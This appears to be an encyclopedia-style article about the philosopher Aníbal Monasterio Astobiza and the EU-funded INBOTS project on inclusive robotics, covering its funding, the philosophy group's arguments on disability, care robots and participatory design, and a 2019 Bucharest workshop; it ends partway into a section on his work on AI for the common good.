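# Aníbal Monasterio Astobiza and the INBOTS project on inclusive robotics

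## The INBOTS project, its philosophy group and the 2019 commentary

INBOTS (Inclusive Robotics for a Better Society) was a European Union project on robots that work close to people. It ran from January 2018 to June 2021 and had 25 partners, including universities, robot makers and a national standards body. They studied the legal, ethical, commercial and educational questions these robots raise and wrote recommendations, but did not build any robots for the project. A small group of Spanish philosophers in the project argued for what they called *inclusive robotics*, the view that robots should support people's abilities and participation in social life, as well as their care.

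Aníbal Monasterio Astobiza, one of the six philosophers, was first author of the group's 2019 commentary on the project in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. He studied philosophy at the University of Deusto and earned a doctorate at the University of the Basque Country with a thesis on social cognition. He still gave the latter university as his affiliation in 2019. According to his website, he also held postdoctoral stays at Oxford, at Harvard and at the Institute of Philosophy of CSIC, the Spanish National Research Council. He now works at the Universidad de Granada and publishes as Aníbal M. Astobiza.

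### Aims, partners and money

INBOTS was about *interactive robots*. The consortium defined an interactive robot as "any robot that is interacting in close proximity with humans" in the grant text on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds. José Luis Pons, the CSIC engineer who led the project, gave exoskeletons as his first example in CSIC's *Interview to JOSE LUIS PONS*, and added social and service robots. An exoskeleton is a wearable robot whose joints run parallel to the wearer's own. It applies force to the limbs, either to retrain someone after neurological damage or to strengthen and protect a healthy body. The project later extended its market studies to collaborative factory robots and surgical robots, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*.

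This definition depends only on distance, so it covers both a trained worker beside a factory arm and a person with dementia beside a care robot. The two differ greatly in how freely they agreed to be near the machine and how easily they can walk away from it.

The consortium thought the main obstacle was that engineers, companies, lawyers and users did not understand one another well enough to settle the field's technical and non-technical questions. INBOTS therefore organized its work around four groups of stakeholders, which it called pillars: technical experts; business experts; experts on ethical, legal and socio-economic matters; and a group combining end users, policy makers and the general public. Their debates were meant to produce a model of responsible research and innovation for robotics and to strengthen Europe's position in the industry.

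Responsible research and innovation is the European policy idea that the people a technology will affect should help shape it from the start. The term is used broadly in practice. The Human Brain Project, a large European neuroscience programme, used it for neuroethics, foresight, public engagement and ethics support. INBOTS held a workshop on the subject in Madrid in July 2018. None of the listed speakers represented users. According to the workshop booklet, INBOTS's *Responsible Research and Innovation in Robotics* (2018), the panel on responsible innovation dealt with university patents, spin-out companies and intellectual property for robotics firms. María Amparo Grau Ruiz, the law professor at the Complutense University of Madrid who led the project's legal and ethical work, closed by arguing for tax incentives for companies that meet their stakeholders' needs.

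Poor communication may not have been what held robots back, and one reason for doubt came from inside the project. Britt Östlund, a professor at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, led the work on how society adopts robots. In KTH's *Why is social uptake of interactive robots lagging behind in Europe?* (2020), she called the low uptake in social care startling, since more than a billion euros had gone into research and development for an ageing population under the EU's previous research programme alone. Industry had used robots for decades, and hospitals had adopted surgical robots and exoskeletons for stroke patients. Östlund offered two tentative explanations. The consultancy McKinsey had estimated in 2017 that about 36% of work in the care sector could be automated, compared with almost all work in industry. And the care of older people is low-status work, done mostly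 by women and often badly paid. Better communication between engineers and lawyers would change neither of these. She also pointed out that the European statistics on the use of robots covered only people aged 15 to 64, which leaves out the children and old people for whom many care robots are meant.

The Commission funded INBOTS under grant 780073 of Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. The grant was a "coordination and support action", which pays for meetings, reports and networks. *Proyectos internacionales liderados por el centro*, a list from Instituto Cajal, the CSIC neuroscience institute where Pons worked, gives the total as €2,982,973.75. That is an average of about €119,000 per partner over three and a half years. EUROBENCH, a second robotics project at the institute, started in the same month and had €8.2 million to develop ways of testing walking robots and exoskeletons.

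Partners' websites disagree on when the project ended. DIN's *INBOTS*, from the German standards institute, and University of Leeds' *Inclusive Robotics for a better Society (INBOTS)* both give 31 December 2020, which was the planned end date. The later date of 30 June 2021, given by Instituto Cajal, is right, because the project's final report covers work up to that day, including a closing conference in May 2021. CORDIS lists a coordinator and 24 participants, and DIN names 24 partners besides itself, so both count 25 organisations, and both lists cover 12 countries.

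DIN's list of the 25 partners includes universities and research centres, the prosthetics makers Össur and Otto Bock, Fiat's research centre, the Barcelona company PAL Robotics and a construction firm. Östlund counted end users among the partners, but no organisation of disabled people or of older people appears on the list. Users instead shared an advisory board with other stakeholders, according to CORDIS's *Inclusive Robotics for a better Society (INBOTS)*. That is a rather limited role in a project that had "inclusive" in its title and whose method was to bring everyone together.

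The partners divided the work into seven packages: support for small companies; law, ethics and socio-economic questions; education; standards; regulation and risk; public uptake; and outreach. The Commission had asked for the results as white papers, and most of the packages produced one. The 2018 workshop booklet lists Pons as principal investigator, but Instituto Cajal's list names a colleague, Juan C. Moreno. The role may have passed from one to the other.

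### The philosophers

The philosophy group, a small part of INBOTS, consisted of Txetxu Ausín, Mario Toboso and Daniel López, all at CSIC's Institute of Philosophy in 2019, with Manuel Aparicio at the University of Murcia, Ricardo Morte at the University of Granada, and Monasterio Astobiza. CSIC's *Inclusive Robotics for a better Society (INBOTS)* names only Ausín and Toboso as members and records the institute's share of the money as €82,717.95. That is under 3% of the project's budget.

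Most of the group also co-wrote work for a second project, EXTEND. The footnote to their paper on assistive robotics, *Un marco ético-político para la robótica asistencial* (2019), by Aparicio Payá, Toboso Martín and colleagues, credits EXTEND alongside INBOTS and a Spanish research project on ableism. EXTEND was another Horizon 2020 project, a "research and innovation action" that CSIC coordinated from January 2018. Its engineers set out to develop tiny wireless devices that a doctor can inject into a muscle to record its electrical activity and stimulate it. According to CORDIS, the devices were intended to calm tremor in people with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor, and to link people with spinal cord injuries to wearable robots. The teams had carried out experiments with healthy volunteers and with patients, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, which runs to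 June 2022. They had also studied the non-technical barriers to such implants and the policy debate on human enhancement. López was the contact for an online EXTEND workshop on ethics.

The philosophers were writing about disability alongside engineers who were trying to restore movement to damaged bodies. The two kinds of work are harder to reconcile than the project's talk of synergy suggests, and the models of disability below show why.

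### The commentary

*Bringing inclusivity to robotics with INBOTS* (Monasterio Astobiza, Toboso et al., 2019) is the group's most visible publication and its shortest. The one-page paper appeared in the April issue of the first volume of *Nature Machine Intelligence*, on page 164. It has seven authors: the six philosophers, in the order Monasterio Astobiza, Toboso, Aparicio, Ausín, López and Morte, and then Pons, the engineer in charge of the whole project.

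This account of the group's ideas is based on its longer papers, including the Spanish paper of 2019 and Toboso, Morte and colleagues (2020), *Robotics as an Instrument for Social Mediation*, which appeared in a volume of papers from the first INBOTS conference, in Pisa in October 2018. All six philosophers signed both papers. Monasterio Astobiza is listed fourth on the 2019 paper and third on the 2020 one, but readers cannot tell from either list whether a given argument is his rather than Aparicio's or Toboso's.

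CORDIS's list of INBOTS publications includes neither the commentary nor anything else by the six. Most of the listed publications are about Italian law, rehabilitation engineering and the teaching of robotics. The omission means that the philosophers' views should not be treated as the project's, but it doesn't prove that the consortium ignored them, because such lists are often incomplete and this one stops in 2020.

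### Disability, rights and capabilities

The group started with *assistive robotics*, meaning robots built to help or care for people who need support, usually children, older people and disabled people. Aparicio Payá and colleagues mention Paro, an animal-shaped Japanese robot for company and interaction; Riba, which lifts and carries people who cannot easily move; My Spoon, which helps people with limited use of their arms to eat; and Nao, which teachers use with autistic children. The authors often call disability *functional diversity* (*diversidad funcional*), a term used in Spain to describe differences in how bodies and minds work as part of ordinary human variety.

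That choice of words reflects a dispute between two models of disability. The *medical model* defines disability as a physical, sensory, cognitive or mental deficit in the person, caused by illness or injury, and sees treatment or rehabilitation as the way back into society. The *social model* defines it as the economic, political, cultural and physical barriers that society creates for people with impairments. If a wheelchair user cannot get into a library, the social model attributes this to the steps at the entrance rather than to her impairment.

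The choice between the medical and social models affects what an engineer sets out to build. Pons told CSIC's interviewer that the purpose of an exoskeleton, for someone with neurological damage, is to rehabilitate physical disorders, and that standing up brings "undoubted psychological benefits" to a person who otherwise never leaves a wheelchair. That is the medical model's aim, whereas the philosophers favoured the social model. A person may well want both an exoskeleton and a ramp, and neither model rules out either device. Under the social model, however, an exoskeleton can never be enough, and a person does not have to walk before she can take part.

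The group found the social model in the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006 (the *Disability Convention* from here on). Its preamble describes disability as the result of an interaction between people with impairments and the barriers of attitude and environment around them. This is milder than the purest form of the social model because it still includes impairment in the explanation of disability. Three of the Convention's commitments matter most to Aparicio Payá and colleagues: respect for dignity across the whole range of human functioning; accessibility, which the Convention treats as a right and which calls for products that nearly everyone can use; and participation, meaning the chance for disabled people to take an active part in decisions about policies that affect them. The group applies the commitment to participation to robots,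 asking that disabled people have a say, in person or through representatives, in every phase of introducing robots.

A treaty states rights without fully explaining why people have them or how much each person is due, so the group turned to the *capability approach*, begun by the economist Amartya Sen and developed by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. In this approach, how just a society is depends on what people are really able to do and be, rather than on national income. Nussbaum drew up a single list of basic capabilities for everyone, including health, bodily integrity, education, emotional development, the company of others, political participation and work. Each has a minimum level, and a person below it on any of them lacks a life worthy of human dignity. She also objected to theories of society as a contract between independent adults, because such a contract can leave out people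 who depend heavily on others.

Under this approach, evaluating My Spoon involves more than counting calories. A feeding robot that works only in an institution's dining room may support its user's health without helping her hold a job or eat out with friends, which also count on Nussbaum's list. Aparicio Payá and colleagues thought that the assistive robotics of their day had focused too much on the medical items on the list, such as survival, health and physical safety. They proposed inclusive robotics as an alternative and set out four design principles for it.

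## What makes a robot inclusive

Aparicio Payá and colleagues argue that assistive robotics should become inclusive robotics. They give three reasons: social barriers cause much of what people call disability; everyone is vulnerable and depends on others at some point in life; and justice requires support for all the basic capabilities, not just health.

### From assistive to inclusive robotics

Some evidence on the first premise comes from disabled people. For *Improving Inclusivity in Robotics Design* (2022), de Saille, Kipnis and colleagues held three online workshops with 20 physically disabled adults in the United Kingdom, aged 26 to 74 and mostly under 50. They asked how a robot might improve the participants' lives and what would make one useful. Eight people joined a structured discussion of care. Six built Lego models and explained what the models represented. The other six planned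 a morning for Jamie, an invented disabled man who had to get to work.

The Jamie group talked about the growing lack of public toilets, which some members could need suddenly and urgently. This is a barrier in the social model's sense, since a council could remove it without treating anybody. But 18 of the 20 participants had conditions that began in adulthood and either come and go or get steadily worse, and every group worried about how much their abilities varied from day to day. One participant said that knowing you are going to be sick is worse than being sick, which more toilets would not change. The Disability Convention's wording, in which impairments and barriers produce disability together, fits these accounts better than a pure social model does. The researchers lacked the expertise to work with people with cognitive or mental health conditions and left them out, so the findings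 may not hold for people with dementia, for whom many care robots are meant.

The second premise is that everyone depends on others. According to Aparicio Payá and colleagues, every adult needs physical, emotional or financial care at times, and nobody manages without family, friends or colleagues. They write that people nevertheless usually associate care with children, old people and disabled people, and treat the independent adult as the standard. They add that people attribute dependence to a person's body or mind, when the cause may be a lack of respect from others or surroundings that exclude the person.

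Someone can also be dependent in one way and autonomous in another. The six philosophers borrowed a distinction between making a decision and carrying it out from a fellow philosopher, Xabier Etxeberria. A woman who cannot lift a spoon can still decide what to eat, and with whom. A year later, in *Personal autonomy in elderly and disabled* (Morte, Toboso et al., 2020), they wrote that personal autonomy is possible because people recognise human rights in one another and protect them.

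Everyone is vulnerable, so everyone has a reason to help pay for assistive technology, but that doesn't determine who should get it first. Nussbaum's minimum levels are more useful for deciding that. If a person falls below one of them, her society is treating her unjustly, and she has a stronger claim to a robot than someone who would merely find one convenient.

The third premise also comes from Nussbaum, who holds that good assistance covers every capability on her list. Aparicio Payá and colleagues found it curious that in 2017, eleven years after the Disability Convention, UNESCO's expert commission on the ethics of technology had discussed care robots only as a matter of health.

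This premise supports conclusions about the design of robots less strongly than the authors allowed. A society can support learning, friendship, work and political life in many ways, so no single machine has to cover them all. A feeding robot isn't flawed because it doesn't help its owner to vote. The premise does count against a government that spends its whole robotics budget on medical and safety devices. The authors moved between these two levels, applying one of their four principles to assistive robotics as a field and the other three to robots and their designs. They also accepted that, on their broad view, there is no sharp line between assistive robotics and the robotisation of buildings and institutions in general.

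### Helping a carer or replacing one

The authors raised the prior question of whether people want robots in care at all. They set aside machines that produce things a person needs, such as meals or clean clothes, because these continue a long line of household technology and seemed less troubling. For the direct care of a person, they distinguished two uses. In *complementary use*, a robot helps a human carer, who supervises it. In *substitutive use*, the robot takes the carer's place and no human is physically there. In one of their examples, a robot toy is a complement when a parent plays with the child and the toy together. It becomes a substitute if the parent leaves the child with it for much of every day, and the child's care suffers badly.

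Aparicio Payá and colleagues favoured using robots to complement human carers rather than replace them, partly because somebody has to take over when a robot breaks down. In a hospital, robots could make nursing jobs more attractive and free up time for patients, provided the hospital does not then cut the number of nurses. Replacing carers could relieve staff shortages and spare people from bad carers, but it would also eliminate jobs. In *Robótica social asistencial con perspectiva de género centrada en las personas*, a study of robots for ageing at home, Poyatos-Pérez likewise considers both carers and users, and notes that most carers in Spain are women.

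Complementary use is expensive, however, because a family that keeps its human carer and also buys a robot has to pay for both. The authors foresaw a *robot gap* between households that can afford this and households that cannot, and they called for redistributive policies to narrow it. Their preference for complementary use makes the gap harder to close, because a family saves on wages only if the robot replaces the carer. Without public money, richer people could have a carer and a robot while poorer people have only the robot. The authors repeated the writer Evgeny Morozov's warning that enthusiasm for care robots may hide the collapse of the public institutions that ought to sustain care. Affordability also came up in two of the three British workshops.

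The authors had two deeper arguments against substitution. First, they argued that genuine care needs human contact, because it includes an emotional bond that grows from being physically present with someone. A robot may detect and respond to emotions, but the person can know that its own emotions are simulated, so it offers simulated care at most. Citing the robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey, they added that care without any direct human contact could amount to cruel treatment. Second, they feared that people who left all care to robots would lose the capacity to give their time and effort to others.

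Most of the British discussion group agreed that a robot cannot care. One member compared expecting kindness from a robot to expecting "love from a blow-up doll". Another pointed out that a person can wipe your face warmly and gently, or as if wiping down a surface, and that the act alone does not mean they care about you. But the group also observed that love does not guarantee good care and that receiving care can dehumanise a person. Some members were happy for a robot to do practical jobs that they would not call care. In the Lego group, a man at risk of cardiac arrest imagined a robot that monitored him, learned about him and was "like a person" to him.

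Designers can misjudge what users want. De Saille's team cites a 2019 study in which Bradwell and colleagues compared the views of assisted-living residents and roboticists on pet-like robots. The residents strongly preferred lifelike animals that responded to speech or obeyed commands. The roboticists, who had pictured old people as rather passive, considered these qualities less important.

Some people may prefer a machine to a human carer, at least for some tasks. Aparicio Payá and colleagues accepted a European ethics advisory group's view that dignity includes a right to choose between human and robotic care. Citing Nussbaum, they also warned about *adaptive preferences*, wants that people have adjusted to fit what they can get. The Lego group gave an example when it suggested that robotic care might be the only way to maintain a good quality of life, even for people who did not want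 it. A preference for a robot is much better evidence of what someone wants if a human carer was also available. But if the person had that choice and still took the robot, her right to choose conflicts with the general case against replacing human carers. Aparicio Payá and colleagues did not say which should take priority.

### The argument from reasons

The second argument was that care rests on an exchange of reasons. A daughter who feeds her father acts for reasons, not only because of causes such as the illness that follows from not eating or the law that punishes neglect. He can understand her reasons, question them and object. Although she is stronger, they have equal rights, and by exchanging reasons they can decide what should happen without either imposing it. Following the philosopher David Casacuberta, Aparicio Payá and colleagues held that algorithms could not include reasons,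 "at least today" (*al menos hoy por hoy*), so a robot's care involved only causes.

That claim dates from 2019, and large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, have since made it untrue in its plain sense. A care robot that runs on a language model from 2025 or 2026 can ask a man why he is refusing lunch and be told that his new tablets make him feel sick. It can suggest that he eat later, explain why he should not skip the meal, and change its plan if he has a good answer. A machine can now exchange reasons, if that means offering them, taking account of the other person's and acting differently as a result.

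Causes are at work in the daughter's brain, and nobody concludes from this that she has no reasons, so a defender of the argument needs more than the point that a model only produces text through underlying causes. Responsibility offers a better defence. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, the authors held that people's sense of their own freedom and responsibility rests on their ability to exchange reasons. The father can hold his daughter to what she told him, and she has to live with the result. If the robot gives him bad advice about his tablets, he can complain to the company that made it, but it is hard to see what holding the robot itself responsible would involve. The reasons a model states may also differ from whatever produced its behaviour, although people give false accounts of their motives too. These are good grounds for keeping a human in charge, but they do not show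 that a robot can't take part in an exchange of reasons. The case against substitution therefore now depends mainly on human contact and responsibility.

The authors foresaw that the technology might change, and asked how far a person receiving care would then have to coordinate her reasons with the robot's. They also asked whether having to give way against her will would surrender human freedom to the control of an artefact. These questions have become practical, because a robot that can argue can also wear someone down, and a person who relies on it for her meals cannot easily stop using it.

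Participants in the British workshops wanted help of this kind but were also wary of it. One member of the Lego group hoped for a robot that would push its user along, but with a lasso to rein the user in before things went too far. Another, who had a progressive illness, insisted that he control the robot himself and that nobody else control it remotely: "I want to be in control of my own illness". A robot could satisfy both of them if its user could set and change the limits on how far it pushed. In the discussion group, one person imagined a robot calculating that keeping someone alive for five more weeks would cost £60,000 and would therefore be inefficient. They did not want a machine to make that decision about their father, but thought such efficiency might serve the greater good.

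### Four principles and a feeding robot

For the robots that do enter people's lives, Aparicio Payá and colleagues closed with four principles:

1. *Versatility over time.* Assistive robotics should help to meet the various needs that arise in the different phases of human life.
2. *Functional versatility.* Designers should plan robots to ease the relations of interdependence that occur in different contexts and with varied ways of functioning.
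3. *Individualised intervention.* Robots should mediate a vulnerable autonomy. Their design should attend to a person's particular situations of dependence, which often progress, and also to what the person does independently.
4. *Universal accessibility.* People with different impairments should be able to use the robots, and it should be possible to have robotised environments that help people with impairments to take part in society.

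There is no worked example in the paper, but the feeding robot My Spoon can serve as one. Suppose that its user is a 40-year-old woman who has a progressive muscle disease and works in an office. Versatility over time means that the robot must still work when she can no longer press a button, perhaps by following her head movements or her voice. Functional versatility matters because she eats with colleagues at noon and with her children in the evening. Somebody else has to fill the bowl, so the robot must fit on a crowded table and be easy to understand for a helper who has never seen it before. Individualised intervention means that the robot should do less when she can do more. If her arms are stronger in the morning, it might only steady her hand at breakfast and then feed her at dinner. Universal accessibility requires controls that a person with poor sight or unclear speech could also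 use. It also requires a canteen with a table and a power socket that she can reach from a wheelchair, which her employer, rather than the robot's maker, would have to provide.

People in the British workshops asked for several of the same things without being prompted by the principles, including robots that adapt to changing needs and promote independence. The Jamie group, however, ended up with one or more phone apps to track vital signs, give advice, contact a doctor and find accessible toilets. De Saille and colleagues comment that it was unclear whether these tasks needed a robot. All four principles assume there will be a robot, but a designer who first considers what the person needs may find that a phone does the job for much less money.

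Tailoring a robot to one person can also conflict with making it usable by everyone. Fitting My Spoon closely to one woman's posture and movements makes it less useful to other people, while adding controls for every impairment makes it more expensive and harder to learn. The Lego group noticed this tension between individual needs and mass production. Mandischer, Kraus and colleagues warn in *Intelligent assistants for all* (2026) that tailored assistance may also perpetuate the perceived gap between disabled people and others, and they call for technology that benefits everyone equally. The Spanish philosophers similarly feared that robots might become a visible sign that someone needs help.

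Adjustable settings on a common machine would remove part of this conflict. Nussbaum's theory suggests an order of priority for the rest. She thinks many people with impairments could live as fully independent adults if public space suited them, so Aparicio Payá and colleagues put accessible surroundings first and personal assistance second. That order is sensible for steps and doorways, but a woman who cannot lift a spoon needs a tailored device to eat with before a better canteen can help her much.

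A manufacturer also cannot tell from the principles when it has done enough. They do not specify how many kinds of impairment My Spoon should accommodate, or how many years of declining strength. Nussbaum's capabilities have minimum levels, but the authors set none for robots. The last stage of the British study shows how much more detail engineers need. The researchers gave six roboticists and designers a map of the themes from the three workshops and asked them to specify a robot that would be feasible within three to five years. The specification had to cover the robot's benefits and beneficiaries, functions, interfaces, performance goals, operating conditions, and practical matters such as size and maintenance. The researchers did not expect a usable specification from this first attempt, but they concluded that a sequence of such workshops, with engineers joining at the design stage,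 could produce results that engineers can act on.

Toboso Martín and Grau Ruiz (2021), members of the philosophers' own circle, acknowledged in *Vivir con robots. Reflexiones éticas, jurídicas, sociales y culturales* that progress towards a truly inclusive robotics would still require identifying and analysing how innovators evaluate robots for social values such as inclusion. Until someone does this, the four principles are useful as questions to put to a designer, but a buyer could not use them to certify a product. The Lego group suggested a standing group of disabled people who would work with designers throughout. Such a group could at least judge whether a particular robot was good enough for its members.

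### Children's rights

The 2019 paper counted children among the users of assistive robots but based its account of rights on a disability treaty. The six philosophers later extended their approach to children's rights in a five-page chapter, *Interactive Robotics and Children's Human Rights* (Aparicio, Toboso and colleagues, 2022). It appeared in *Interactive Robotics* (2022), which Grau Ruiz edited from the project's closing conference. The same volume contains their chapter on disabled people, *Technological Change and Regulatory Protection of the Autonomy of People with Disabilities* (Toboso, Aparicio and colleagues, 2022).

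Children fit the premise of universal vulnerability well, because everyone has been a child and children's dependence is ordinary and mostly temporary. Robots for children also need to be versatile over time, since a robot that suits a five-year-old will probably not suit the same child at ten. The 2019 paper's reliance on informed consent and a right to choose between human and robot care is harder to apply to young children, because a parent usually consents and chooses for them.

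García, Levinson and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Key Challenges in Child-Robot Interaction Using Haru4Kids* that children were more hesitant than their parents about sharing data with third parties. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 1989, gives children who can form their own views a right to express them on matters that affect them, so a company that wants to put a robot in a child's bedroom should ask the child as well as the parents. In *Children's Fundamental Rights in Human-Robot Interaction Research*, DiPaola, Charisi and colleagues (2023) systematically reviewed how studies of people and robots deal with children's rights.

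## Which values go into a robot, and who should choose them

Asking a child about a robot matters most while its design can still change. By the time the robot reaches a child's bedroom, its makers have decided what it records, whom it alerts and who can switch it off. The philosophers' second main idea is about such decisions, and they presented it in three short chapters of the volume from the 2018 Pisa conference.

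### How makers' values reach a home

In their chapter on robots as instruments of social mediation, Toboso, Morte and the other four philosophers start with the people who use a robot. According to the abstract, a community relates to a robot through a *discourse*, meaning the community's values, practices and ways of picturing the machine. The people who conceived, designed, built, marketed and distributed the robot also have a discourse, and their choices give that discourse a physical form. When others use the robot, the makers' discourse may alter theirs. Robots therefore change what people do in a place and the values typical of it.

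A monitoring robot in an older person's home shows how this could happen. Suppose that Carmen, who is 84, lives alone, and her daughter buys her a small wheeled robot that detects falls. An engineer has set the alarm to miss almost no falls, which results in several false alarms a month. A product manager has left the camera recording by default because recordings help improve the software. The marketing department sells peace of mind to adult children, who pay the subscription, so the controls are on the daughter's phone. The product works as if Carmen's privacy matters less than her daughter's worry, even if nobody at the company ever thought so.

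Habits in the home then begin to change. The neighbour who used to ring the bell every morning stops coming, since the robot would detect a problem. The daughter sees that her mother was up at three and phones to ask why. After a year, the family may come to believe that a good daughter checks the app and that a sensible mother puts up with the camera.

That last change is the least certain. Carmen might hang a tea towel over the camera, and the neighbour might keep visiting because she likes the company. The philosophers claim only that the makers' discourse "might come to modify" that of the users, and studies of real households would be needed to find out how often this happens.

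It is also unclear which values the makers should have built in. In *Cartography of the Values Involved in Robotics*, López, Monasterio and colleagues (2020) approach this question through axiology, the study of value. In their abstract they take a pluralist position, which holds that there are several basic values that can't be reduced to one. In Carmen's home these might include safety, privacy, company and her daughter's sleep, and no calculation gives the correct setting for the alarm. The chapter cites the 2018 Moral Machine experiment, an online survey in which people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare. Their answers differed between regions.

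Manuel Aparicio Payá was first author of the third chapter, *Discursive Frameworks for the Development of Inclusive Robotics* (2020), whose title uses the same notion of discourse. Toboso Martín and Grau Ruiz later explained its political implications. Each community may have its own discourse about a robot's benefits and harms, and they thought open public debate between communities should be a necessary condition for interactive robots to improve welfare and social justice. This condition is probably too strong, since a hospital can buy a robot that helps its patients without a public debate. It is more plausible for robots in the home, where people disagree about what counts as help.

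### From values to participation

The group concluded that the people a robot affects should take part in designing it. Toboso Martín and Grau Ruiz asked whether users, consumers, politicians and affected social groups shouldn't also be involved, given that a technology results from many people's decisions and that technical and economic values usually prevail in them. López and colleagues also linked their account of values to responsible research and innovation.

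The claim about values doesn't support the conclusion by itself. Fire doors and tax forms also reflect somebody's values, and few people want to help design them. If the company gave too little weight to Carmen's privacy, a regulator could require an off switch, or the company could consult an ethicist. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) relied on experts in this way in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*. They drew up a list of concerns and values from the research literature and checked it in focus groups with technology ethicists. They set aside stakeholders' own values, reasoning that earlier research had explored these widely. Their online tool, the *HRI Value Compass* from Ghent University and Politecnico di Milano, helps researchers find the values relevant to a project. A designer could use it to learn that privacy matters in Carmen's home, but not that her neighbour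 might stop visiting because of the robot.

The argument needs a further premise, which could be about either users' knowledge or their rights. Users know things about their lives that designers don't, as roboticists showed when they misjudged what old people wanted from robot pets. Users may also have a right to take part. The Disability Convention's commitment to participation supports this premise, and de Saille and colleagues write of a right to be involved in shaping one's future care. Either premise would complete the argument, but the second requires more of companies. A company that only wants Carmen's knowledge can interview her and then do as it likes, but if she has a right to take part, she must be able to change the outcome.

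Much participation falls short of that. De Saille and colleagues found that developers generally seek users' expertise only after securing funding and making the first design decisions, and often only once they have a prototype to test. At that stage, Carmen can say that the robot's voice is too loud, but it is late to ask for one without a camera.

The purpose of consulting people matters as well as the timing. In its report to the Commission on CORDIS, the consortium described its legal and ethical debates as a way to overcome "non-technical barriers" to the uptake of robots. Toboso Martín and Grau Ruiz thought public engagement essential for finding good answers to delicate ethical questions and for securing the public's acceptance and trust. De Pagter (2023), in a critical study of EU policy on robotics and AI, also notes that the policy emphasises building trust. The aims of finding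 good answers and winning acceptance can conflict. If a consultation is meant to get people to accept robots, it fails when the group decides against them, even if the group decided well.

Some projects give participants a larger role. In *Disability Rights and Robotics* (Savage and Curran, 2023), disabled people and family carers worked with students and academics as co-researchers on how robotics could support disability rights. In *Caring through design?*, Sánchez-Criado and Rodríguez-Giralt (2016) describe En torno a la silla, a Barcelona collective that makes technical aids and publishes its work for others to use. They call its method "joint problem-making", because participants work out together what the problem is before anyone solves it. If Carmen took part in this way, she might conclude that she needs a neighbour with a key rather than a robot.

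Even when people really do participate, they may disagree. Carmen may want the camera off while her daughter wants it on, and nobody asked the home help, whom it also films. Pluralism makes this harder, since people who care about different things can all be reasonable. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who gave a keynote at the Pisa conference, distinguished an inclusive research process from an inclusive product in *Inclusive Robotics and AI* (2020). For example, a workshop open to everyone and attended by twelve daughters and two mothers could still produce a robot that none of the mothers can switch off. Coeckelbergh also said that what an inclusive society requires depends on one's political views about justice.

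Someone therefore needs the final say on some questions. There is a good case for letting a person who has a robot in her home veto recording, unless she can no longer understand the decision. The group's commitments to autonomy and dignity support this, but a general call for everyone to take part doesn't determine who should decide.

Participants can't settle everything at the design stage either. Toboso Martín and Grau Ruiz report that INBOTS's work on public acceptance led to the conclusion that nobody can predict what an interactive robot will mean in practice, or what value it will have, without considering the social context in which people will use it. If that is right, even a well-run design workshop could have missed the effect on Carmen's neighbour. Vallès-Peris (2021), in *Repensar la robótica y la inteligencia artificial desde la ética*, asks for permanent public scrutiny of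 how care robots are designed and introduced, and for a debate that includes those involved in care. Scrutiny after the sale fits the philosophers' account of changing values better than consultation beforehand, because the values change while people are using the robot.

### The Bucharest workshop of March 2019

The group presented its case to roboticists at the European Robotics Forum in Bucharest on 20 March 2019. The programme, euRobotics' *Workshops ERF 2019* (2019), lists a 90-minute workshop on ethics and corporate social responsibility for inclusive robotics. Its main aim was to bring out conflicting definitions of inclusiveness. Monasterio Astobiza had a ten-minute slot for a talk titled "Design for inclusiveness and disability".

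Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, a legal scholar at Leiden University who helped to run the audience session, wrote up the workshop with Grau Ruiz. They report that Monasterio Astobiza warned that companies developing inclusive robots should consider the functional diversity of end users and the needs of disabled people. He also said that the design and construction of robots had to satisfy values such as inclusiveness and difference. This is one of the few statements from the project that are his alone. It asks for less than the group did, which was that disabled people have a say at every phase.

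Freygarður Thorsteinsson, of the prosthetics maker Össur, put more weight on the law. He told the workshop that companies must comply with regulations from the beginning, especially in medicine, and that ethical guidelines were not enough.

The audience then voted on several questions. Forty percent agreed at least partly that they were very concerned about robots in society and daily life, and about 57% disagreed. The organisers reported that 54% thought designers paid too little attention to vulnerable groups. Asked whether robotics needs public regulation to become inclusive, 58.62% agreed, 20.69% were unsure and 20.69% were sceptical. In the discussion, some people wondered whether self-regulation might work better.

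The organisers estimated that 30 to 40 people were in the room. Judging from the percentages, each of these questions received between 29 and 37 votes, and 58.62% looks like 17 votes out of 29. If three of those 17 had voted otherwise, regulation would not have had a majority.

Most of the participants worked in or around robotics. That makes the result on vulnerable groups more interesting, because people rarely have a motive to exaggerate the failings of their own field. However, as printed, the question was whether designers take vulnerable groups' needs into account, so agreement would mean the opposite of what the organisers reported. Participants also complained that the questions could be read in different ways.

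The organisers were also surprised that most of the audience did not know what responsible research and innovation was. INBOTS had by then been promoting it for more than a year, and the philosophers' case for participation depended on it. When the organisers asked whether it was easy to put into practice, about 41% answered "don't know".

In a companion workshop on public policy and the future of work, which drew fewer votes, about 82% thought that the use of robots in healthcare should depend primarily on the needs and preferences of patients and users. Two thirds also thought that healthcare workers should be able to refuse to work with robots, for example by declining to wear an exoskeleton, without risking their jobs. These principles conflict when a patient wants a robot to be used and the nurse refuses to work with it.

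Fosch-Villaronga and Grau Ruiz called for European regulation to improve legal certainty and steer assistive robots in the right direction. They thought the best form was probably a mix of minimum mandatory requirements and incentives for voluntary measures. There are good arguments for common rules in a single market, but the votes add little to them. The question at the workshop on inclusiveness was about public regulation in general, and the audience was made up of specialists. *Gathering Expert Opinions for Social Robots' Ethical, Legal, and Societal Concerns* (Fosch-Villaronga, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux, 2019) also drew on four expert workshops. Such meetings are a reasonable way to collect issues, but they can't show what the people who will live with robots want.

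### Monasterio Astobiza on AI for the common good

At the Bucharest workshop, Grau Ruiz suggested that robot companies align their business with the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims for 2030 that range from ending poverty to protecting the oceans. Monasterio Astobiza took up the same goals in *Inteligencia Artificial para el bien común (AI4SG)* (2021), published in the CSIC journal *Arbor*. He is the sole author, so the article is better evidence of his own views than the group's papers are.

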